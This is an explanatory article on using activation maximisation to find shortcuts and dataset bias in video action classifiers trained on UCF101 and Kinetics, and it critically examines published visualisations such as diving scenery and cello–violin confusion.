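# Using feature visualisation to find shortcuts and dataset bias in video classifiers

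## Action recognition, dataset bias and shortcuts

Feature visualisation is a way of finding out what part of a neural network responds to. A program generates an image or video that makes that part respond strongly, and a person inspects the result. When the network classifies actions in videos, the result sometimes suggests that it scores well only partly because of the action, and partly because of an accident in how people filmed or collected the training videos. The best-known example is a network that seems to tell applying eye make-up from applying lipstick partly by whether the eyes move.

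### What an action classifier takes in and puts out

Action recognition is the task of naming what someone does in a video. An action classifier takes a short clip, outputs a score for each action on a fixed list, and picks the action with the highest score. The output unit that gives an action's score is called that action's class unit. During training, a program adjusts the network's weights (the many numbers that determine how it turns input into output) until the scores agree with labels that people gave to thousands of example clips. The network can learn to use any regularity in the clips that helps it get the labels right, so the score for "playing piano" need not depend on anyone's playing.

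Some of these regularities are static cues, such as scenery, objects and clothing, which are visible in a single frame. A motion cue is information that only a sequence of frames contains. Feichtenhofer, Pinz and Zisserman (2016), in *Convolutional Two-Stream Network Fusion for Video Action Recognition*, point out that a still image is enough to recognise archery, but that walking and running, or yawning and laughing, can look alike in a still image.

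Researchers often give a network direct access to motion by first computing optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction each pixel moves from one frame to the next. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, split each pixel's displacement into horizontal and vertical parts, so that the flow between two frames becomes a pair of grey images, and stacked ten such pairs to cover a short stretch of time. These images lose colour but keep the outline of whatever moves, such as the archer's hand and bow that stand out clearly in the paper's illustration. They also record camera movement, since a pan shifts every pixel at once. To reduce that effect, Simonyan and Zisserman subtracted the average displacement from each map.

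Their two-stream network consists of two image-recognition networks. The appearance stream reads single colour frames and could be pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The motion stream reads the stacked flow and has to learn from videos alone. Each stream scores all the classes, and a final step either averages the two sets of scores or combines them with a small additional classifier. On UCF101, the standard test set of the time, the appearance stream alone classified 73.0% of the clips correctly, the motion stream alone 83.7%, and the better combination method 88.0%. The survey *SMART-Vision* (2025) calls the design a major turning point because earlier systems had not represented space and time explicitly.

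A network that combines the streams only at the very end cannot learn what is moving where. Brushing teeth and brushing hair, for example, both involve a hand moving back and forth, and differ in whether the hand is at the mouth or at the hair. Feichtenhofer, Pinz and Zisserman therefore joined the streams earlier, at the last layer that still preserves positions in the image. Units after that layer can respond to a certain look and a certain movement in the same place. Two years later, *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?* (Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues, 2018) applied feature visualisation to this fused design. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (Karim and Wildes, 2023) describes how computer vision has since largely moved from such convolutional networks to transformers, but transformers, too, can learn only from their training videos.

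### UCF101 and its source videos

The network that Feichtenhofer and colleagues visualised had learned to recognise actions from UCF101. Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012) built this dataset at the University of Central Florida from YouTube videos, after removing irrelevant ones by hand. It has 13,320 clips in 101 classes, about 27 hours in total, and the average clip lasts just over seven seconds. The 2012 release added 51 classes, including Apply Eye Makeup and Apply Lipstick, to an older set of 50.

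How the clips are grouped is more informative than their total number. Each class has 25 groups of four to seven clips, and Soomro and colleagues mention that clips in the same group share features such as the background or the actors. This is because each group's clips come from a single long video, according to *UCF101*, the dataset's official page from the university's Center for Research in Computer Vision (CRCV). A class with about 130 clips therefore comes from about 25 recordings.

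CRCV warns users not to split a group between the training and test sets, because a network tested on other clips from a video in its training set would score deceptively well. The three official splits follow this rule, according to *Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods* (2016). TensorFlow lists 9,537 training clips and 3,783 test clips for the first split. If the groups are roughly equal in size, that is about eighteen source videos per class for training and seven for testing.

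Eighteen training videos are few enough for an incidental feature to match the label. Suppose that most of the lipstick videos show a person talking to a webcam, while most of the eye make-up videos come from a salon. Nothing in the training data would then mark the webcam as incidental and the lipstick as essential, since both go with the label. If the pattern is a coincidence among the eighteen training videos, it might not hold in the seven test videos, which would reduce the network's accuracy. But if it reflects a habit of the people who upload such videos, it will run through all 25, and it will persist in every official split because the splits only divide the same 25 recordings in different ways.

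Other datasets recur in this literature. HMDB51, released in 2011, has 6,766 clips of 51 actions from films, YouTube and other web sources. Kinetics is far larger, with 400 classes and roughly 300,000 clips according to Li and Vasconcelos's *Improving Video Model Transfer with Dynamic Representation Learning*. The second version of Something-Something, whose labels name a movement but refer to the object only as "something", has 174 classes and about 220,000 clips. A larger dataset doesn't by itself fix the webcam problem, because adding videos averages out coincidences but not habits in how people film an action.

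### Dataset bias and shortcuts

In UCF101, "playing piano" is the only class whose videos show a piano. A classifier can therefore identify the class by detecting a piano, without detecting whether anyone is playing it. *RESOUND* (Li, Li and Vasconcelos, 2018) gives this example and notes that it also holds for ActivityNet, another large video dataset.

The association between pianos and the label is a dataset bias, a regularity in how people collected a dataset that links a class to something other than what defines it. A network that relies on the piano to recognise the class uses a shortcut, a cue that predicts the class in the dataset but is not part of the action and fails when conditions change. Given a video of someone dusting a piano, that network will probably predict "playing piano". The bias in the videos makes this shortcut possible, but a network trained on UCF101 might still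 have learned to detect moving hands on a keyboard, so one has to examine each trained network to find out.

(Terms differ between authors. Li and colleagues reserve "dataset bias" for the fact that an algorithm can do well on one dataset and badly on another, and call the skew in the data itself "representation bias", for which they also propose a measure.)

Li and colleagues consider some biases acceptable. If detecting people helps to recognise actions, they argue, then an action classifier should detect people. They worry that researchers could solve a sufficiently skewed dataset with object detectors and then conclude that recognising actions is just recognising objects. They also point to biases in scenery and in how people are framed. A classifier can tell a basketball dunk from soccer juggling by the court or field behind the player. Videos of hair brushing are mostly close-ups of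 faces, whereas military marches tend to appear in long shots full of uniforms.

Those cues are all static, but a network that relies on motion has not necessarily learned the action either, because motion can be as incidental as a backdrop. If people usually film one sport by following the athlete with the camera and another with the camera on a tripod, the flow maps of the two classes will differ whatever the athletes do. Subtracting the average flow vector would remove only the part of the camera's movement that is uniform across the frame. The moving eyes in the lipstick videos are another incidental motion cue. Removing static cues from a dataset also does not ensure that a network has to learn the whole action. Li and colleagues recall that two early datasets, KTH and Weizmann, were filmed in controlled settings with little in the scenery to exploit, yet brief snatches of motion were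 enough to separate most of their classes.

### Why an ordinary test split does not reveal a shortcut

Researchers usually test a classifier on clips held back from training. This catches a network that has merely memorised its training clips, but not one that has learned a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues show why with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Any of at least three rules would solve this problem: go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. New pictures made in the same way fit all three rules, so a high score on them cannot show which one the network uses. When Geirhos and colleagues put the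 stars and moons in other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on position.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a higher-stakes example, a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. It scored reasonably well on test images from those hospitals but much worse on X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, using signs such as a metal token on the scans, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there.

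Li and Vasconcelos give an example for video. If horseback riding is the only class with a horse in it, a classifier can score highly on the test clips just by detecting horses. The fault shows only on clips from elsewhere, for instance when the classifier has to distinguish riding a horse from chasing one. (Detecting horses would not quite be enough in UCF101, which also has a class for horse races.) Keeping the groups of UCF101 apart ensures that the test recordings are new to the network, but it does not solve this problem, because the recordings still come from the same website and the same people chose them for the same purpose.

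In the 2014 results, the appearance stream was right on 73.0% of the test clips and the motion stream on 83.7%. These shares add up to 156.7%, so both streams must have been right on at least 56.7% of the clips. For over half of the clips, then, either the look of a frame or the movement is enough by itself. When a network with access to both gets those clips right, we can't tell from its score which of the two it used. Later networks made the overlap larger. Li and colleagues cite one whose appearance stream reached 85.1% on UCF101 from three frames.

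### Ways of inspecting a trained network

Researchers can test the network on different videos, but they need an idea of what to change. Alternatively, they can examine the network for hints about which cues it uses. The simplest method is to run it on many real clips and collect the ones that activate a given unit most strongly. For the "playing piano" class unit, these would presumably be videos of people playing the piano. Because they would contain a piano, a pianist, moving hands and quite possibly a living room, researchers could not tell from the clips which of these had raised the score. The method is also limited to what the researchers' clips include.

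An attribution map marks the pixels or frames that contributed to the prediction for one clip, commonly by working backwards through the network to see how much a small change at each pixel would alter the score. If the map for a piano clip highlights the body of the instrument but not the hands, that is a reason to suspect a shortcut, although another clip of the same class may give a different map. The map also shows only where the evidence is, so a bright patch over someone's eyes could be due to their colour, shape or movement.

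Feichtenhofer and colleagues used activation maximisation, a form of feature visualisation that, unlike an attribution map, needs no clip. A program starts by feeding the network random noise in place of a video. It calculates whether raising or lowering each value in the input would increase the activation of a chosen unit, then changes all the values slightly in the favourable direction. It repeats this until the input stops changing much. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed and only the input changes. Penalties called regularisers keep the result reasonably close to natural images and motion. Without them, the program tends to produce patterns unlike anything a camera could record.

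The result is the unit's preferred input, which for a fused two-stream network consists of a colour image for the appearance stream and a short sequence of optical flow for the motion stream. Feichtenhofer and colleagues show an example for a unit deep in their network. The image contains blobs of various colours, and the flow contains round patches moving in straight lines. They think the unit could help to recognise billiards, which seems fair, though the label is their interpretation and not an output of the network.

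Some researchers prefer to visualise features without real clips, because any set of examples would introduce its own bias. Instead, a program adjusts every pixel of a synthetic video to increase a unit's activation, producing the unit's preferred input. If a piano appears in that input, it is because the unit responds to something piano-like, not because a researcher chose a clip with a piano in it. However, since the preferred input is not real footage, the cue that determines the score on an actual clip of someone at a piano may be a different one.

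## Early class visualisations that showed scenery and objects instead of the action

In 2016, before Feichtenhofer and colleagues, two groups applied activation maximisation to action classifiers trained on UCF101. One group found what looks like a scenery shortcut.

### Diving in Temporal Segment Networks

The finding came out of work on a new training method, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced in *Temporal Segment Networks* (2016). In the longer journal version, *Temporal Segment Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (2017), they argue that an ordinary two-stream network processes too short a stretch of video at a time to learn how an action unfolds. Their method divides each training video into segments of equal length and picks one short snippet at random from each. The same network scores every snippet, and the program averages the scores and adjusts the weights so that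 the average better matches the label. With only one segment, this is ordinary two-stream training.

To see what the networks had learned, Wang and colleagues used *DeepDraw*, a notebook by the GitHub user auduno that performs activation maximisation on the class units of image classifiers. It could produce only colour images, so they adapted it to optical flow. *Action Deep Draw*, a modified copy of the notebook, works with networks trained by their method. They picked five classes at random from UCF101 (tai chi, punching, diving, long jump and biking) and five from ActivityNet (pole vault, zumba, skateboarding, rock climbing and cheerleading). The random choice at least rules out a search through all the classes for the most striking pictures.

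Wang and colleagues describe the Diving class in the most detail. When the network was trained without segments, the appearance stream's visualisations for this class showed mainly water and diving platforms rather than a person diving, and the motion stream responded mostly to the movement of waves. After training with segments, the appearance visualisation was dominated by a human figure in several poses, which they interpret as stages of a dive. They mention similar changes for long jump and skateboarding, and conclude that networks trained on single frames or other short-term information tend to rely wrongly on scenery and objects as evidence of the action.

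The water and the platform are static cues. The waves are a motion cue, but they are just as incidental to the dive, since a ball thrown into the pool would make much the same waves. UCF101 also has classes for breaststroke, front crawl and cliff diving, so water alone would not identify Diving, though water and a platform together probably would.

Pretraining may partly explain why objects were so prominent. The 2016 version of *Temporal Segment Networks* also visualised a network without pretraining. In the journal version, an appearance stream trained from scratch classified 48.7% of the clips in the first UCF101 split correctly, compared with 84.1% for one pretrained on ImageNet. Much of the pretrained stream's accuracy therefore comes from features it first learned for recognising objects in photographs.

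Wang and colleagues write that the networks trained with segments seem to model the long-range structure of an action. But these networks average the scores of a video's segments, so reordering the segments would not change the video's score. The several poses may mean only that the class unit responds to a diver at any stage of the dive, though that would still be an improvement on responding to water.

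Training with segments does not always make the person appear in the visualisation, either. Feichtenhofer and colleagues later visualised a network trained this way on HMDB51. In the appearance stream, the class unit for riding a bike responded strongly to spokes and bicycle frames, while the motion stream's unit for the same class responded to a cyclist coming towards the camera.

### Why the gain in accuracy does not settle the matter

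On UCF101, the two streams together classified 92.4% of the test clips correctly without segments and 94.9% with seven segments, about a third fewer errors. Wang and colleagues tested both networks the same way, averaging scores over 25 snippets from each video, so the difference must come from training. The figures don't establish that the first network made mistakes because it relied on scenery, or that the second improved because it had learned to detect people.

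The accuracy figures are averages over 101 classes, and Wang and colleagues give no separate figure for Diving. The test clips also show platforms and pools, so a network that relied on them might even lose accuracy if it stopped using this shortcut.

The motion stream gained more than the appearance stream, although one would expect the opposite if scenery had been the main problem. The motion stream rose from 88.3% to 90.1%, and the appearance stream from 85.0% to 86.4%. The difference is larger on ActivityNet, where the motion stream rose from 61.4% to 72.8% and the appearance stream from 82.0% to 84.0% (in mean average precision, the usual measure for that dataset). Incidental movements such as waves may have done more harm than scenery, but it seems at least as likely that the motion stream benefited from more varied snippets.

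Segments could plausibly weaken a scenery shortcut. A single random snippet may come from a moment before anyone has jumped, and training on it links an empty pool to the label "diving". With seven snippets, the model can learn the label from those that show the diver. But if segments worked this way, taking each class's highest snippet score instead of the average should also help, and this variant reached only 92.4%, no better than training without segments.

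The amount of training could matter too, because each video contributes seven snippets to an update instead of one. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, tracked an image classifier's class unit for swimming trunks during training. Early on, the images synthesised to activate the unit showed people against a blue ocean, but by about 300,000 updates they showed the trunks themselves. The method stayed the same, so extra training might also partly explain the diver in the later images. Testing whether the network still relied on the pool would require removing the pool from real videos, as later researchers did with other backgrounds.

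### Preferred videos without continuity

Nguyen and colleagues also visualised a UCF101 classifier, the recurrent video network LRCN, which Donahue and colleagues had published in 2015. LRCN processes each frame with a convolutional network, then passes the results in sequence to an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next. In principle, this lets it use the order of the frames.

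Instead of changing pixels directly, Nguyen and colleagues used a generator, a second network that had learned to turn a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. They searched for the code y that maximises

Φₕ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Here G(y) is the image the generator produces from the code y, and Φₕ is the activation of unit h in the classifier. The second term is a regulariser that keeps the numbers in the code small, with a weight λ of 0.005. Because the generator was trained on ImageNet photographs, its output tends to resemble a photograph whichever unit one visualises.

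For LRCN, they synthesised a 160-frame video for each of the 101 class units, matching the length of the training videos. The videos looked sensible, though not as good as their best still images, but the transitions between frames were not smooth. In the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe the videos as sets of uncorrelated frames of an activity, such as a basketball game.

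The lack of continuity is only weak evidence about LRCN. The formula has no term that favours smooth change and the generator produces still images, so the video would have been smooth only if smoothness raised the score. But a method that penalises change over time, such as the regularised activation maximisation that Feichtenhofer and colleagues later used for two-stream networks, could have hidden the problem by producing smooth videos for LRCN.

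Nguyen and colleagues therefore turned to real videos. Shuffling all the frames of a video did not substantially change LRCN's decision, though they give no figure for how often it changed. This suggests static bias, which is relying too much on static cues when a model should recognise an action by its motion. The test does not show which static cues LRCN used. A shuffled diving video still contains frames of a diver in mid-air and of the pool, so a network that recognised the diver's pose would also keep its decision after shuffling. Nguyen and colleagues suggest retraining LRCN so that it learns how frames follow one another in real videos.

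### Preferred images and accuracy on Kinetics

In the 2019 journal version of their study, Feichtenhofer and colleagues extended their visualisations to a two-stream network trained on Kinetics. The streams were not connected during training, so one can compare a class's preferred image with the accuracy of the appearance stream alone. They showed 20 of the 400 classes, including a row of classes that the appearance stream recognised with over 90% accuracy and a row that it recognised with under 15%.

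The preferred images for the first group included objects that clearly identified the class, so chess and squash, for instance, were easy to recognise. Feichtenhofer and colleagues mention no such objects for the second group, whose actions they consider hard to recognise from appearance alone. The appearance stream probably does well on a class when a distinctive object or setting accompanies the action. That does not settle whether it is using a shortcut, either with a chessboard or with the piano in UCF101.

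However, clear preferred images do not always go with high accuracy. The supplement to *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* compares the 15 classes that an ImageNet classifier recognised best with the 15 it recognised worst, and the images for both groups looked equally good. Nguyen and colleagues think that the low scores came from pairs of very similar classes, such as tiger cat and tiger. A Kinetics class could likewise have a clear preferred image but low accuracy if another class involved the same object. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the ImageNet images were made with a generator that tends to produce realistic images, and Feichtenhofer and colleagues did not use one. Still, the ImageNet result is a reason to look at more than 20 classes before treating a vague preferred image as a sign that a class lacks a distinctive object.

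### Small samples and judgement by eye

Wang and colleagues visualised ten classes and discussed one in detail, and the Kinetics comparison covers a twentieth of the dataset's classes. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised a video for every UCF101 class, but reported only a general impression of them. All three groups judged by eye what the preferred inputs contained. None reports asking viewers who did not know the class to describe the pictures, and a viewer who already knows that the class is Diving can find a diver among coloured shapes much more easily.

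The choice of settings adds to this problem. Nguyen and colleagues tried many random combinations of settings and kept those that produced the best-looking images. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was, so an image that is easy to interpret does not necessarily produce an especially strong response in the network.

Of the three groups, only Nguyen and colleagues backed up their visualisations with altered videos. They shuffled the frames, which tests whether a network uses their order but not whether it uses scenery. To test for scenery, one could hide the water in a diving video, or the board in a chess video, and see whether the class score falls. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune describe a comparable test on still images. They synthesised images that would make a captioning version of LRCN output the sentence "A bird is sitting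 on a branch", and obtained branches and trees without any birds. They then used Photoshop to remove the bird from a photograph that the network had captioned correctly, and the new caption still mentioned a bird.

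## How activation maximisation explains two common confusions

Feichtenhofer and colleagues report that the network they examined most closely labelled 15% of the PlayingCello clips in UCF101 as PlayingViolin, and that its major confusions were between BrushingTeeth and ShavingBeard. To look for the causes, they computed and compared the preferred inputs of these four class units. The conclusions one can draw from such a comparison depend on how the program produces the inputs, especially on the penalties that keep them smooth.

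### From noise to a preferred input

The network has the fused two-stream design, with each stream based on VGG-16, an image-recognition network. Each stream passes its input through thirteen convolutional layers, whose units respond to patterns at particular positions. The streams join after these layers, and two layers of 4,096 units each combine information from all positions. The final layer has one unit for each of the 101 classes.

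The program fills the colour image and the flow sequence with random noise and runs the network forwards to obtain the activation of the chosen class unit. It then works backwards from that unit, splitting where the streams join, through the appearance stream to the colour image and through the motion stream to the flow. This produces a gradient, which contains a number for each colour value and displacement that gives the direction and strength of its effect on the activation. The program multiplies these numbers by a step size, adds them to the inputs and repeats the process from the forward pass, with smaller and smaller steps, until the inputs settle.

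Because the network fuses the two streams, the image and the flow develop together during optimisation. Whether a brown patch in the image raises the cello score may depend on what is moving in the same place, so each change to the flow can alter the gradient for the image.

The same procedure works for units in the middle of the network. Unlike a class unit, which has only one activation, a convolutional unit has one at each position, so the program increases the sum over all positions.

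Feichtenhofer and colleagues updated the pixels using Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm that keeps a running average of recent gradients and divides each update by the square root of a running average of their squares. If the gradient for one pixel stays at 1 and the gradient for another stays at 0.01, both pixels move by about the same amount. If they had added the raw gradient at each step instead, a few sensitive pixels would have changed quickly and the rest would have stayed close to the initial noise.

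The program also shifts the input sideways and up or down by a random distance during the optimisation. Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Deep insights into convolutional networks for video recognition*, the journal version of the study. Repeated downsampling reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 positions by the end of the convolutional part, so neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart in the input. A gradient passed back through this coarse grid affects pixels differently depending only on where they lie. Random shifts of up to 32 pixels line the grid up with different pixels each time, which evens out these differences and generally gives better pictures. According to the same paper, the shifts matter more in very deep networks.

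Feichtenhofer and colleagues accepted that a generator like the one Nguyen and colleagues used produces more impressive pictures, but objected that the result then depends on the generator and its training data as well as on the network under study. Avoiding a generator is sensible when the aim is to find dataset bias, because a generator trained on photographs might add a realistic face or instrument, and one could no longer tell how much of it was due to the class unit. The drawback is that only penalties keep the input natural, and they contain no information about what faces or cellos look like.

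### The objective and its two penalties

Written out, the program looks for the input x that maximises

⟨a(x), e_c⟩ / (ρ² â) − λ_B R_B(x) − λ_TV R_TV(x)

Here x stands for the image and the flow together. It is an array with height H, width W, duration T and C channels, which hold the colours and the components of the flow. The list a(x) contains the activations of all the units in the chosen layer, and e_c is a list of the same length with a 1 in place c and 0 everywhere else. The product ⟨a(x), e_c⟩ is therefore the activation of unit c. If c is the class unit for PlayingCello, this is the network's score for that class.

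The denominator puts units on a more comparable scale. The number â is the highest activation that unit c reached on a set of real validation clips. If â is 20 and the current input gives an activation of 30, the ratio is 1.5. The number ρ is the size of the unit's receptive field, the region of the input that can affect it. For a class unit, ρ is 404 pixels, which is wider than the input, so every pixel can affect the unit.

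The remaining terms are the regularisers R_B and R_TV, with weights λ_B and λ_TV that determine how much each penalty counts. R_B penalises large values. For each position in each frame, let m be the overall size of the values there, which is the square root of the sum of their squares across the channels. Then

R_B(x) = Σ m^α, provided that m ≤ B everywhere, and +∞ otherwise

The sum runs over positions, B is the largest size allowed, and α determines how steeply the penalty rises. Feichtenhofer and colleagues set B to 160 and α to 3 for the colour image. A pixel with the value 80 in all three colour channels has a size of about 139 and is allowed, while one with the value 100 has a size of about 173 and is not. Below the limit, halving a pixel's values reduces its penalty to an eighth. The penalty stops the program from raising the score with a few extreme pixels.

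R_TV, where TV stands for total variation, penalises abrupt changes:

R_TV(x; κ, γ) = Σ [κ(h² + v²) + γt²]

For each value in the input, h is its difference from its horizontal neighbour, v its difference from its vertical neighbour, and t its difference from the value at the same position in the next frame. The sum runs over all positions, frames and channels. The weight κ controls smoothness within a frame, and the slowness weight γ (χ in the 2018 version) controls smoothness over time. Both reflect the assumption that neighbouring pixels and successive frames in natural video tend to be similar.

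### Settings

The weights for the colour image are λ_B = 1/(HWB^α) and λ_TV = 1/(HWV²), where B is the maximum pixel size of 160 and V is B/6.5, or about 24.6. Feichtenhofer and colleagues took these values from earlier work on reconstructing images from a network's activations, and chose them so that the two penalties would have similar influence. A pixel at the maximum size adds 1/(HW) to the weighted penalty on large values. When κ is 1, a step of 24.6 between two neighbouring pixels in one channel, about 15% of the maximum, adds the same amount to the weighted smoothness penalty.

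The smoothness penalty has ten times as much weight for flow as for appearance, because Feichtenhofer and colleagues assume that flow is generally smoother. This is reasonable for a moving arm, whose pixels all travel in roughly the same direction even if its sleeve is striped. With the other constants unchanged, a step of only about 7.8 between neighbouring flow values would incur the same penalty as a step of 24.6 between colour values. The preferred inputs should therefore show broad patches of motion and little fine detail, whatever the unit responds to.

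The program applies the penalties to the image and the flow separately, and Feichtenhofer and colleagues varied κ and γ only for the flow. In some experiments they gave κ and γ the same value, trying 10, 5, 2.5 and 1. At 2.5 and below, rapidly varying patterns took over and artefacts appeared in the background. In the other experiments, including those on the confused classes, they kept κ at 1 and set γ to 10, 5, 1 and 0. This gives four versions of each unit's preferred motion, from the slowest-changing (γ = 10) to one that can change freely over time (γ = 0).

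### Steady flow and reversing flow

Despite its name, the "slowness weight" γ penalises changes in movement between successive flow maps, not fast movement. Suppose that all the pixels in a patch of the flow input move together horizontally, so that h and v are zero inside the patch. The table follows one of these pixels through four successive flow maps, with positive numbers for movement to the right. The last two columns give that pixel's contribution to R_TV before multiplication by λ_TV.

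| Motion of the patch | Flow in the four maps | Changes between maps | γ = 0 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slows and turns back | 2, 1, −1, −2 | −1, −2, −1 | 0 | 60 |
| Reverses every time | 2, −2, 2, −2 | −4, 4, −4 | 0 | 480 |

For the last row, the three squared changes are 16 each, which add up to 48, and multiplying by 10 gives 480. Steady movement adds no penalty at either setting, because the flow records movement and the penalty applies to changes in the flow. Movement at 20 pixels per frame would also add no penalty if its speed and direction stayed the same.

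The penalty on large values is also the same for steady and reversing flow. With α at 3, each of the four maps contributes 2³ = 8, for a total of 32. At γ = 0, the program will therefore produce the reversing version if it activates the unit even slightly more. At γ = 10, the reversing version has to raise the activation enough to offset the penalty of 480. The penalty for a gradual turn is an eighth as large, so the visualisation of a unit that responds to back-and-forth movement will tend to show a slower version of that movement.

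The penalty compares successive flow values at each fixed position and does not follow objects. When a small ball rolls steadily across the frame, a pixel in its path might have the flow values 0, 2, 0, 0. The changes are 2, −2 and 0, so the penalty at γ = 10 is 80, even though the ball never changed speed. Motion avoids the penalty only at pixels that stay inside the moving region. A high slowness weight therefore favours large regions that keep moving in place over small objects that travel.

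### How the slowness weight changes the picture

Feichtenhofer and colleagues found that many units respond to much the same motion at every setting. For example, one unit in the fourth block of convolutional layers preferred blobs that moved upwards. The movement was smaller with the temporal penalty than without it, but the direction stayed the same and all versions strongly activated the unit. They take this as a sign that the network has learned to recognise a direction of motion at a range of speeds, which would help it recognise running at any pace.

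For other units, the setting changes what the unit appears to respond to. One unit in the layer where the streams join seems to be related to PlayingTabla, the class for playing a pair of Indian hand drums. With κ and γ both at 10, its preferred image contained a skin-coloured blob, and the preferred flow contained horizontal motion in the same place. Feichtenhofer and colleagues suggest that this could be the movement of a drummer's head. With γ at 0, the drum became more prominent, with shapes like hands and arms around it, and the flow oscillated rapidly where the hands would strike. A viewer who saw only the heavily smoothed version might conclude that the network recognises tabla playing by drummers' head movements, which would be a shortcut, while one who saw only the other version might conclude that it recognises drumming.

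Both conclusions could be partly right, since a unit can respond to several things. But the tabla unit is a good reason to look at all four slowness weights before deciding which motion cue a class depends on. It also shows the effect of joint optimisation, since the colour image changed along with the flow even though the penalties on the image stayed the same.

Another limit is that brightness in the flow pictures can't be used to compare movement between sequences. Red shows horizontal displacement, with positive values to the right; green shows vertical displacement, with positive values downwards; and blue shows the size of the movement. Feichtenhofer and colleagues stretch the values of each sequence to fill the available range, so a bright patch moves a lot compared with the rest of its own sequence but may move less than a dim patch in the picture for another class.

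### Cello and violin

For PlayingCello and PlayingViolin, Feichtenhofer and colleagues compared the preferred images and the flow at all four slowness weights. They concluded that the subtle difference between the two classes is the alignment of the instrument. If the network tells the instruments apart by their angle, we would expect mistakes when a clip shows an instrument at an unusual angle. They write that the videos the network confused fit this explanation.

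This account is plausible because a cellist sits with the instrument upright between the knees, while a violinist holds it roughly level under the chin. The network also seems to use orientation elsewhere. Its preferred inputs for the clean and jerk, in which a standing lifter pushes a barbell overhead, have mostly vertical regions beneath the weight. Those for the bench press, in which the lifter lies on a bench, have mostly horizontal ones. The two instruments also produce some similar activity inside the network. A chart in the journal version shows which classes most strongly activated certain hidden units on test videos. For one unit two layers before the class units, the top ten include both PlayingCello and PlayingViolin, along with the flute, the guitar and the sitar.

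However, the two versions of the study differ on which alignment goes with which instrument. In 2018, Feichtenhofer and colleagues described the cello as horizontal and the violin as vertical, and wrote that the violins in the confused videos were not vertical. In the journal version, they describe the cello as vertical and the violin as horizontal, and write that the violins in the confused videos are not horizontal.

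The later wording agrees with how people hold these instruments. The journal version doesn't list a new analysis of cello and violin among its additions, so the change most likely corrects a slip. Even so, the explanation read equally well with the directions swapped. Both versions describe one angle in the pictures and another in the confused clips, and the two observations seem to support each other. If the pictures had shown an unmistakably upright cello, it would have been hard to call it horizontal in the 2018 caption. It seems more likely that the pictures contain elongated structures that are open to interpretation, and that knowing the class names strongly influenced how they were interpreted.

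A horizontal streak in the cello class's preferred input could be the bow rather than the cello. Cellists draw the bow from side to side across upright strings, so the bow and the cello's body are nearly at right angles. The bow and arm should be more prominent in the flow than the cello, which hardly moves. A viewer could therefore find both a vertical and a horizontal structure in the same class and would have to decide which one is the instrument.

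The explanation of the confused clips is also puzzling. Feichtenhofer and colleagues report that the network labels cello clips as violin, so we would want to know whether those cellos were held at an odd angle. Yet both versions describe the alignment of the violins. Perhaps Feichtenhofer and colleagues meant the cellos, or perhaps they were also thinking of violin clips labelled as cello.

It is also unclear how many clips the explanation has to cover. The first official split of UCF101 has about 37 test clips per class, so if the 15% refers to a single split, that is five or six clips. These could all come from one cello recording. That recording might be filmed from an unusual angle, but it might also be dark, have a violinist in the background, or show only the player's upper body.

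One could test this explanation by recording the angle of the instrument in every cello test clip, including those that the network classified correctly, and comparing the error rates for upright and tilted cellos. If tilted cellos were just as common among the correctly classified clips as among the misclassified ones, the angle would not explain the confusion. Feichtenhofer and colleagues give no such figures in either version, so alignment remains a reasonable hypothesis suggested by the preferred inputs.

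### Toothbrush and razor

The preferred inputs for BrushingTeeth and ShavingBeard are very similar, which suggests a different explanation for this confusion. In both, Feichtenhofer and colleagues see the local appearance of a face and lips, and a linear structure moving near the face that could be the handle of a toothbrush or a razor. They do not find the small details that would distinguish the two tools, and conclude that this is why the network confuses the classes. They do not give an error rate for this pair.

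This explanation depends less on interpreting small details than the one for the cello and the violin. A viewer who mistook the lips for a chin would still see that the two preferred inputs resemble each other. The explanation also fits the videos, because in both actions someone stands facing the camera or a mirror and moves a thin object back and forth with one hand close to the mouth. At 224 by 224 pixels, the head of a toothbrush may be only a few pixels wide.

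But the method could make the two classes look more alike than they are to the network. The smoothness penalty heavily penalises the kind of detail that distinguishes a brush from a razor. In an image of bristles, for example, a row of pixels might alternate between 0 and 20 in one colour channel. Leaving out the common factor 1/(HW), each step adds (20/24.6)², or about 0.66, to the smoothness penalty. Each bright pixel adds only (20/160)³, or about 0.002, to the penalty on large values. The bristles would appear in the preferred input only if the class unit responded to them strongly enough to outweigh these penalties. The network could therefore make some use of such a texture even if it never appeared in the preferred input.

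The objective has a similar effect. It includes the chosen class unit's activation but does not subtract the activations of other classes. A face with a moving stick may raise the scores for both BrushingTeeth and ShavingBeard, and so appear in both preferred inputs. But the network classifies a clip by picking the class with the higher score, so a small difference can determine the result. If that difference depends on foam on the cheeks, for example, the foam need not be prominent in either picture, because the face and the tool contribute far more to each score. Maximising the difference between the two scores could show what separates the classes, although Feichtenhofer and colleagues do not report doing this.

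Similar preferred inputs for the two classes do not show that the network cannot tell a toothbrush from a razor. If it could not tell them apart at all, it would have misclassified about half of the clips from the two classes. But the errors and the preferred inputs together suggest that whatever it learned about the tools is weak compared with what it learned about the setting and movement they share.

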